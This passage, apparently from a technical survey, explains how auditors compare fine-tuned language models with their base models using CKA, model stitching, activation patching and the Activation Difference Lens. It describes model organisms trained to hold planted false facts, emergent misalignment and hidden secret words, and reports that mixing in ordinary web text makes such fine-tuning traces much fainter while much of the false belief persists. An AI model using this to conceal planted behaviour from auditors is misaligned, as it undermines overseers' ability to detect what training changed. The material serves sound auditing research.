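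The amount of change also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025), a paper on cheaper fine-tuning, reports little change after training on two paraphrase tasks, but a clear drift in the upper layers after training on sentiment and grammar. The largest differences are not always in the late layers, however. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the same model made by full fine-tuning and by QLoRA, a method that trains a few added weights on a compressed model. Most pairs diverged towards the final layers, but in one model, Ankh Base, the early and middle layers diverged and the final layers became similar again.

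Repeating a measurement with other seeds only partly shows what caused a change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computed CKA at each layer on 150 prompts and found the largest change at the third-to-last layer. The scores across layers had a correlation of 0.99 among three fine-tuning runs with different seeds. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but fine-tuning on quite different data might have produced the same pattern across layers. The paper describes the result as correlational.

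In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training in small reasoning models. CKA dropped when supervised fine-tuning turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It stayed high when the DeepSeek model was trained for much longer with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. CKA ignores rotation, so a rotation of the activations alone cannot explain the drop in the first pair.

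They also compared the two models in each pair by finding each token's five nearest neighbours among all the tokens' activations. The overlap between the two models' sets of neighbours, measured as the number shared divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets, averaged 0.052 for the supervised pair and 0.455 for the reinforcement-learning pair. The second figure corresponds to sharing roughly three neighbours out of five. So the models in the reinforcement-learning pair had a similar broad arrangement of tokens, as CKA indicated, but many of the tokens' nearest neighbours differed.

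### Scores from too few inputs

CKA can also be high only because a study used few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when coordinates greatly outnumber inputs. For independent random numbers with p coordinates and n inputs, the expected score is about p / (p + n), or 0.99 with 4,096 coordinates and 30 inputs.

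With few inputs, CKA scores can be inflated because each input's dot product with itself is positive in both models, and these products dominate the two lists of dot products that CKA compares. The correction described in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) sets these products to zero. For ordinary linear CKA on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores settled at about 10,000 images.

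*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports one of the few recent measurements on siblings. It compares four robot-control models, built on a language model and fine-tuned on different sets of tasks. Their CKA, computed from only 30 images, was 0.998 to 0.999 at a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than random numbers do, which reduces the inflation from small samples, but these scores still need a control. The paper includes a suitable one for another model, where shuffling the rows of one table, so that activations no longer belonged to the same inputs, reduced a score of 0.79 between two layers to 0.02. In the sibling experiment, changing the output format altered the late layers more than changing the set of tasks did. An auditor who compared only one fine-tuned model with its base could easily mistake the effect of the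 format for an effect of the data.

### Changing the score without changing the function

The three worked cases keep CKA high while activations change. The reverse is also possible. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider a set of activations and a copy of it. They divide the inputs into two groups and, in the copy, move one group a distance c in any direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy tends to

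(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √D.

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's mean activation in the centred original, x is a single centred activation, and D is the effective number of dimensions, which is low when most of the variance lies in a few directions. If the smaller group is one input out of 10,000, with an activation of typical length, and D is 100, the limit is about 0.001, so one sufficiently extreme activation can make two otherwise identical sets look unrelated.

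Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's activations and moved those for one class of images away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to 0, even though the same simple classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activation of just one image out of 10,000 also reduced CKA drastically, but only when it was moved very far. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeated the experiment with shifted groups, and CKA fell again.

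In another experiment, they trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers similar by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also made the chart of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, with little loss of accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to alter CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They are more worried about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from the internet. Auditors often work with such models. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and being clear about the kind of similarity each one captures.

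Two theoretical results also show why a low score is ambiguous. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical sets of activations lowers their CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs two sets related by an invertible linear map, so they contain the same information. Their CKA is 2M / (M² + 1), where M can be arbitrarily large, and at M = 10 the score is already only 0.20.

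### How well CKA predicts behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do, and to no others. They compared CKA with Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains between two sets of activations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one from each model, along which the activations are most correlated.

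In one test, researchers deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models pretrained with different seeds. By this standard, CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the directions were gone and the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are normally much closer than two separately pretrained models, so CKA would probably detect smaller losses if the threshold were the typical distance between fine-tuned models that share a base.

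Their larger test checked whether models that were further apart also behaved more differently. The table gives rank correlations between distance and the difference in accuracy, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What varied among the BERT models | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
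| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Word-overlap test | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The third row is the most relevant because it covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT model. In that row, CKA was moderately related to behaviour but did worse than both alternatives. None of the measures was much use in the last two rows.

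CKA did better in a later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets. No measure did well everywhere, and CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

CKA ranked first overall but was weak on some tests. For one test, the researchers trained groups of BERT models on sentences containing an artificial clue to the correct label, and varied how reliable the clue was. They then checked whether models from the same group looked more alike than models from different groups. On sentiment data, CKA scored 0.38, where 1 means perfect separation, and the best measures, which compare nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. On the corresponding test with an image classifier, CKA scored 1.00. An auditor would want to detect reliance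 on such a clue. However, the BERT models in this benchmark came from different pretraining seeds, so the figures may not carry over to siblings. The tests of separation also used only the last hidden layer.

### Which measure suits fine-tuned copies

Kornblith and colleagues built CKA to compare networks trained from different random starts, and most of its blind spots follow from that purpose. Such a comparison has to ignore rotation to be useful. Their best argument for giving more weight to directions with high variance is that these networks develop similar high-variance directions, and that distances along them have proved useful. CKA could match corresponding layers across networks with different starts when earlier measures failed, a result that *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also recounts. It remains a reasonable choice for comparing such networks.

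Sibling fine-tunes usually begin with shared coordinates, but a measure that ignores rotation makes no use of them. Procrustes distance also ignores rotation, but it gives low-variance features more weight than CKA does. Ding and colleagues explain that when two sets of activations vary along the same directions by different amounts, Procrustes distance depends on the squares of those amounts and CKA on their fourth powers. If we centre the activations and rescale each set to a total size of 1, Procrustes distance runs from 0 to 2. We can also compute this distance without allowing rotation. The table applies these measures to the worked cases, using the two features with variances of 100 and 1, a mean of zero and a rotation of 90 degrees.

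| Change | CKA | Procrustes distance | Distance without rotation | Mean of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector v added | 1 | 0 | 0 | v |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Small feature replaced | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

A large gap between the two distances means the models may not share coordinates. If the distances are nearly equal, a rotation explains little of the difference, at least along the directions where activations vary most. The mean of δ must be computed separately because centring removes it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* tracks the shift in the mean alongside CKA for this or a similar reason.

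Inspecting the best rotation is less reliable. Chan and colleagues scored how little it spreads each coordinate over the others, where 1 means that each coordinate maps to a single coordinate. Six pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning scored between 0.44 and 0.99. The pair with prolonged reinforcement learning scored 0.16, and the supervised pair scored 0.11. Chan and colleagues describe the rotation that scored 0.16 as nearly a reordering of coordinates. That description is inconsistent with the score, since a completely random rotation of that model's 1,536 coordinates would score about 0.10.

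The spread score is not enough to conclude that supervised fine-tuning scrambled the coordinates. It weights every direction equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary, where the best rotation mostly fits noise. Correlations between same-numbered coordinates were also weak in the supervised pair, but a coordinate can lose its correlation without moving if its content changes.

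Unlike CKA, plain cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same token is sensitive to rotations and constant shifts, which makes it a natural first check on sibling models. But it also keeps the part that all activations share, which can hide differences in the rest. If every activation in both models is the sum of the same constant vector of length 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that is unrelated between the models, the cosine similarity averages about 0.99, while CKA, computed on enough inputs, would be close to 0.

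## Testing whether parts of two models can be exchanged

A similarity score such as CKA compares two sets of activations but doesn't test whether one network's later layers could use the other's activations. Researchers can test this by feeding one model's activations into another model's later layers and measuring how well the combined model performs. Most such experiments compare networks trained from different random initializations, so they insert a small trained layer between the two parts to translate one network's coordinates into the other's. Fine-tuned copies of the same model should not need this layer, and leaving it out makes the test much stricter.

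### Joining two networks with a trained layer

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, called model stitching, in 2015. They worked with image classifiers and found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising objects. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed stitching into a general way of comparing networks. If we call the model that supplies the early layers the sender and the other model the receiver, the procedure is:

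1. Cut both models after layer ℓ. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
2. Insert a simple connecting layer s between them. In a transformer, s is one linear map applied to each token's vector separately.
3. Freeze all the original weights and train only s on the task.
4. Measure the loss of the combined network on new data and subtract the receiver's own loss.

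With S for the sender's early layers and R for the receiver's later ones, the result is

stitching penalty = min over s of L(R ∘ s ∘ S) − L(receiver),

where ∘ means that each part takes the output of the part to its right. A penalty of about zero means that the receiver's later layers work as well with the sender's activations as with their own.

The connecting layer has to be too simple to learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by using a network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially when they cut at a late layer. When they also trained the rest of the combined network, they could no longer use the result to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

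"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" argues for stitching over CKA. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a network's activations lowers CKA, but the connecting layer used in stitching can discard them. A stitching penalty of 3% in accuracy is also easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. Finally, stitching can show which network has the better layers. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, while CKA, which is the same in both directions, could have shown only that the two networks differed.

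CKA and stitching sometimes gave very different results. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* found a stronger case of this disagreement by stitching a network to itself. The connecting layer began as the identity, so the combined network started as an exact copy of the original. The researchers then trained the layer to keep the network's accuracy while lowering the CKA between the activations on its two sides. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. That CKA was lower than the average of 0.92 measured after stitching together networks of a similar type with different random starts.

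This result is evidence against CKA as a guide to function, but it also shows a limit of stitching. The later layers evidently worked with activations quite unlike those they received in training, so a successful stitch does not show that the sender's and receiver's activations are alike.

### Stitching networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together pairs of networks that they knew used different information. Their images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned from images in which only the digit's shape predicted the label, and another from images in which only the background colour did. They trained and tested the connecting layer on images in which each digit had its own background colour, so either clue gave the right answer. They could stitch the colour network into the shape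 network at every layer they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured squares and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits, training the connecting layer only on coloured squares. The combined network classified all the squares correctly, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits. They then replaced the sender's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. This also worked.

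They repeated the experiments with larger networks trained on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. One partner network had learned from "stylised" photographs with misleading textures, which force a network to rely on shape. Another identified birds from recordings of their songs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for cuts before the first block of layers, before the third block and before the final classification layer.

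| Sender | Receiver | First block | Third block | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Stylised photographs | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised photographs | Photographs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Photographs (10 classes) | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise | Photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

These stitches succeed because of how the activations cluster. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, with centres c₁ to c₁₀. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix M for any ten target vectors t₁ to t₁₀ such that Mcᵢ = tᵢ for every i. Ten random vectors with hundreds of coordinates almost always meet this condition. Training on labelled examples finds an M that moves the "red" cluster to where the receiver's later layers output "0", which they would do whatever had produced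 the cluster.

The pairing of clusters with answers can also be arbitrary. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching still worked, especially at later layers. When they made the clusters overlap by adding more noise around the random centres, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

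A test based on next-token prediction is probably harder to pass in this way, because a linear map can freely choose targets for at most as many independent centres as there are coordinates, and a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than that. But a stitch trained on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a request is harmful, would have the same weakness as the digit classifiers.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that stitching can show which network has the better features. The colour network improved the shape network, but at some layers the shape network also improved the colour network. Even stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so some of the improvement came from the connecting layer.

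A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because there may be no suitable linear map or training may not have found one. In the table, the network trained on stylised photographs was a poor sender. Smith and colleagues think this may be because it was the less accurate network on its own task.

### Stricter ways to fit the connecting layer

One remedy is to stop training the connecting layer on the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) recommends direct matching instead. This method chooses the map s that brings the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's activations on the same inputs. It uses no labels and needs only an ordinary least-squares calculation.

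Balogh and Jelasity tested both methods by checking whether they identified each layer of a network as more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network, as any reasonable measure should. Direct matching did so every time. Stitches trained on the task did so 64% of the time for a ResNet-18 image classifier and 24% for a small vision transformer, even though their training had started from the direct-matching solution.

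Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training the stitching layer on the task pushes activations outside the receiver's normal range. They trained separate detector networks to recognise unusual activations at each layer, and these usually distinguished the stitched activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly. When direct matching produced accurate networks, their activations mostly looked normal.

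However, direct matching found the corresponding layer in a transformer trained from another random start only 12% of the time, compared with the 8% expected from guessing among twelve layers. It can also make networks that use different clues look alike. If colour and shape always occur together in the data, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape will both have activations that cluster by class, and a least-squares fit will match those clusters just as training on labels would.

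Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by also checking what the sender ignores. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original image. They then fit the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and test the combined model on real images. If the sender relies on one coloured pixel, an artificial image may need little more than that pixel to produce the right activations. A receiver that uses the whole object will respond very differently to the artificial image than to the original, so the connecting layer learns a mapping that fails on real images.

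They tried this with a sender that relied on coloured pixels inserted into the images and a receiver trained on ordinary photographs. Under the usual procedure, the combination agreed closely with the receiver at late layers, even with direct matching. With artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance. It fell less for stitches between networks that differed only in their random initialisation. This two-way requirement is the best answer so far to the objection from Smith and colleagues, but the experiments cover only image classifiers. Text would be harder because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps.

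Requiring a good stitch from A to B and another from B to A is a weaker condition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows why one direction is not enough. If the receiver makes the best possible use of its activations and the connecting layer can be any function, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the information about the task that the receiver's do. The sender's activations may contain more, so the paper scores each pair by the worse of its two directions. But when colour and shape each determine the label on their own, stitches can succeed in both directions between a network that uses colour and one that uses shape, because each has all the information about the label.

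### Exchanging layers without a connecting layer

An auditor who wants to subtract one model's activations from another's needs to know whether the two models share coordinates. A test with a trained connecting layer can't show this, because if one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, the layer learns the reverse rotation and the penalty is zero. Without the layer, the rotation disrupts the output. Removing the layer also prevents training from pairing clusters of noise with the right answers.

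Bansal and colleagues rejected this direct exchange because it fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. That sensitivity makes the test useless for finding common features in independently trained networks, but informative for fine-tuned copies. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, networks trained from different random starts were joined without a connecting layer. For two types of image classifier with ten classes, the combined networks had average cross-entropies of 6.99 and 4.69 against the receiver's own predictions. Both are worse than the 2.30 they would have scored by giving every class a probability of 10%.

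*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 research post, describes replacing the layers of the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B one after another with the corresponding layers of the chat version, without adding any connecting layers. The model's behaviour shifted smoothly from base to chat as more layers were replaced. With half the layers replaced, it followed instructions but still answered in the base model's blunt style.

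The researchers also asked the mixed models "Who trained you?" Early in the replacement, the models answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". They correctly identified themselves as Gemma, trained by Google, only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network. The researchers suggest that the chat layers represented that the model was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers then supplied the name of the chatbot most common in their training text.

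This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. A base model trained on many ChatGPT conversations might give the same answer without any chat layers, so the experiment needs the original base model's answer to the same prompt as a control. The coherent answers are better evidence that the two versions use similar coordinates, because a large reordering or rotation would almost certainly have produced nonsense. Small changes in coordinates are still possible, since the post gives no loss measurements for the mixed models.

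### Patching parts of a computation

Cross-model patching replaces an activation in one model with the matching activation from another while both process the same text. Unlike replacing whole layers, it can target a single module or token.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used this test to find out why training on arithmetic had made a model better at an apparently unrelated task. The model read sentences that placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes, then had to say what one box contained. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time, while two copies fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time.

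Prakash and colleagues first identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat, while random sets of the same size got almost nothing right. Of the 72 heads, some located the position of the right object in the text, others passed that position on, and a last group used it to look up the object and produce the answer.

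They then copied the outputs of particular groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the last group alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues remark that the fine-tuned models could have encoded this information in entirely different directions or at a different scale, in which case copying the outputs would have failed.

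The second transplant is the better evidence for shared coordinates inside the network, because position information is useful only if later heads in Llama-7B can read it. The last group of heads writes more or less directly to the output, so copying its activations is close to copying the answer and mainly shows that both models convert vectors into tokens in the same way. The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models (the third, Vicuna-7B, was no better than Llama at the task), and Prakash and colleagues caution that results may differ on other tasks.

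### Measuring what a difference does to the output

Patching can also measure how much of an activation difference matters to behaviour. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) starts from the base model's activations and tries to turn them into the chat model's. For a chosen layer, the procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations h_base and h_chat.
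2. Feed h_base into the chat model's remaining layers and record the next-token probabilities q.
3. Compare q with the unaltered chat model's probabilities p by computing the KL divergence, for instance as the sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)).
4. Repeat with h_base + v, where v is some part of the difference δ = h_chat − h_base.

Adding all of δ gives back h_chat, so the KL divergence is then zero. For any other v, the share of the gap that v closes is

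1 − KL(with v) / KL(without v).

Suppose the chat model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible tokens. Substituting base activations changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, for a KL divergence of 0.368. Adding v changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, for a KL divergence of 0.037, so v closes 90% of the gap.

These percentages need not sum to 100%. When p and q are close, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. If v is half of δ, about half of the error remains but only a quarter of the KL divergence, so v closes 75% of the gap. The other half of δ would also close 75%. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the part of δ a crosscoder captured and the part it missed each closed about 60% of the gap. A method that closes most of the gap may therefore still miss much of δ.

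The result also depends on which tokens the average includes. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, the KL divergence over all tokens differed from that over the first nine by more than a factor of three. An average over long answers could easily obscure a behaviour that fine-tuning establishes in the opening words, such as a refusal.

If putting unmodified base activations into the chat model gives a low KL divergence, the chat model's later layers can use those activations, and whatever fine-tuning changed before this layer hardly affects the output on the texts used. The difference δ may still be large, for example at a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0.

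A high KL divergence between the patched model and the chat model could mean that the two original models use different coordinates, or that the base activations lack something the chat model's later layers depend on, such as a sign that the user is asking for something harmful. Comparing it with the KL divergence between the complete base and chat models helps distinguish these explanations. If the patched model diverges from the chat model about as much as the base model does, its later layers may just be continuing the base model's computation. If it diverges much more, particularly on plain text that both original models predict equally well, the base model's earlier layers and the chat model's later layers are probably incompatible.

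An auditor can then fit a connecting layer by direct matching and repeat the test on new text. If a rotation alone removes most of the error, the coordinates have probably moved. Success with a general linear map is weaker evidence, because the map can also supply an average change in content. For example, adding the mean of δ could restore a behaviour that fine-tuning added to every response.

The result also depends on the layer, because patching at layer ℓ tests only the changes fine-tuning made up to that layer. The chat model's own weights still compute the later layers. If fine-tuning altered mainly the last few layers, patching in base activations from the middle of the network would give a low KL divergence even though the two models behave very differently. Repeating the patch at several layers shows where the divergence begins to rise.

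## Reading the difference directly

Patching one model's activations into another can show that a difference matters to the output, but not what the difference represents. To find out, researchers turn δ into a list of tokens or a written description. The tools for this work very well on models fine-tuned in one narrow way, but the simplest of them finds little or nothing on ordinary chat models.

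### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The method requires access to both models, but not to the fine-tuning data:

1. Take 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining collection, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning.
2. Run both models on each text and compute δ at the first five tokens, in the middle layer.
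3. Average δ over the texts, separately for each of the five positions. Each average is a vector, written δ̄.
4. Convert each δ̄ into tokens with two tools, the logit lens and Patchscope, and use it to steer the fine-tuned model.

Averaging isolates whatever fine-tuning changed on every text. Suppose δ on a given text is c + e, where c is the same for every text and e varies around zero. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts leaves c unchanged and shrinks the contribution of e to about a hundredth of its typical size. ADL can therefore barely detect a change that appears only rarely, such as a behaviour triggered by one particular phrase.

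The logit lens applies the model's own output step to δ̄, as if δ̄ were a complete activation from the last layer:

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(δ̄)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling of its activations, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It skips all the layers between the middle of the network and the output, so it can miss information that those layers would have converted into words.

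Patchscope uses those layers. The researcher gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with λδ̄, where λ is a scaling factor. The remaining layers then tend to continue the pattern by predicting whatever token the inserted vector resembles. Minder and colleagues found that the example words affected the results, so they used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly for all three. They tried 30 values of λ and had a language model pick the one that gave the largest coherent set of tokens.

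To steer the fine-tuned model, they added a multiple of δ̄ to its activation at every token while it answered 20 everyday requests. They searched for the largest multiple at which a language model still judged at least eight out of ten answers coherent.

All three tools rescale δ̄ before using it, so they discard its length. A tiny difference can produce a reading as vivid as a huge one, so an auditor has to measure the size separately.

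### Results on models with a known change

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. They had between 1 and 32 billion weights and were of four kinds:

- Twenty models had learned false facts, usually from 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. One set of documents gave false tips for baking cakes, and another reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they in fact rejected.
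- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Training of this kind can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word without revealing it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from a teacher model's number sequences.

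At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. For the cat-loving model, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" although its training data consisted of numbers, so ADL can evidently recover a trait that reading the training data would not reveal.

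A language model judged which tokens were relevant. It knew the purpose of the fine-tuning, which could have made it lenient. Other judges were stricter, but all of them found many more relevant tokens for δ̄ than for the average activations of either model alone, so the subtraction helped. The exception was a version of Gemma 3 1B in which fine-tuning had adjusted all the weights, whereas for most of the other models it had trained only a small set of added weights. The trace of fine-tuning in this version was so strong that relevant tokens appeared even without subtracting the base model's activations.

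The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent received the token lists, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A "black-box" agent received only ordinary answers but could send more prompts. Another language model scored each agent's conclusion against the truth from 1 to 5.

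| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, a score of 2 required identifying only the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher scores required identifying particular false claims. The 91% therefore means that ADL nearly always identified the right subject. It was much less reliable at identifying what the model had learned about that subject.

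According to the paper's abstract, the agent with ADL is over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio depends on the 1% in the last row. The 1% is presumably a share of individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. ADL's advantage is large by any count, but a small change in the 1% would change the ratio a lot. In a single run with a weaker agent, the figures were 60% with ADL and 6% without.

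The black-box agent did best on the guessing-game models, whose answers openly stated that they were playing a game. ADL is most useful where a few dozen ordinary questions would not bring up the subject of the fine-tuning.

Layer and position affected the results less than one might expect. The first few tokens were the most informative, but positions up to about the 128th still carried some information. Patchscope and the logit lens found more relevant tokens in later layers, while steering worked best in the middle layer.

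### Restoring the base model's value along δ̄

A readable direction need not do anything, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model used it. Let u be δ̄ divided by its own length. Both models process the same text, and at every token the researchers replace the fine-tuned activation h_ft with

h̃ = h_ft − (u · h_ft)u + (u · h_base)u.

This changes only the component along u, which takes the base model's value. For example, if u is (1, 0), h_ft is (5, 3) and h_base is (2, 1), then h̃ is (2, 3). The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then run on h̃, and the researchers record how much the loss changes.

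If the direction is a form of overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning documents and lower it on unrelated text. In a test on three small models, averaged over three sets of false facts, removing the direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in every model. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B but raised it slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

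These changes need a baseline, because replacing part of an activation might do harm whichever direction is chosen. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. Randomly chosen directions would make a poor baseline, because the later layers may hardly respond to them.

For Qwen and Llama, these directions had almost no effect. For Gemma, they raised the loss noticeably, and removing δ̄ raised the loss on unrelated text by no more than that. Minder and colleagues attribute Gemma's high baseline to fine-tuning having moved its activations so far that restoring the base model's value along any direction was disruptive. The effect of removing δ̄ on Gemma's fine-tuning documents was still well above the baseline. A high baseline is also a reason to question whether two models still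 share coordinates, although a broad change in content could produce it too.

The rise in loss on the fine-tuning documents is good evidence because the researchers computed δ̄ on other texts, so their procedure did not guarantee the rise. But the rise shows only that the direction helps the model predict those documents. A direction that represented "scientific writing about cakes" would also help, without containing any of the false claims.

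### Why unrelated training data shrinks the trace

The documents in a narrow dataset all share a subject. A constant push towards that subject lowers the loss on every one of them, and nothing in the data penalises the model for applying the push everywhere. Suppose the push saves g nats per token on narrow text and costs c nats per token on other text. If a share p of the training text is unrelated, the push lowers the overall loss only if

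(1 − p)g > pc, or p < g / (g + c).

If the push harms an unrelated document ten times as much as it helps a narrow one, one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones would be just enough to cancel the benefit. A model could also learn to apply the push only after detecting the subject, but the first few tokens contain too little text for that. This may be why those tokens are so informative.

Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping the 40,000 false-fact documents and adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of samples and documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With two samples per document, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning documents barely more than unsteered answers did, though Patchscope still yielded some relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B. Removing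 δ̄ from the models trained at this ratio raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents about half as much as it did in models trained without web text, even though they had trained for three times as many steps.

Dilution also affected how strongly the models believed the false facts, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a test in which the model judged which of two accounts was more plausible. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest dilution removed the trace but also reduced belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer false documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Weaker learning may therefore explain part of the trace's shrinkage, but the Qwen and Gemma results suggest that a model can keep most of a false belief with a much fainter trace.

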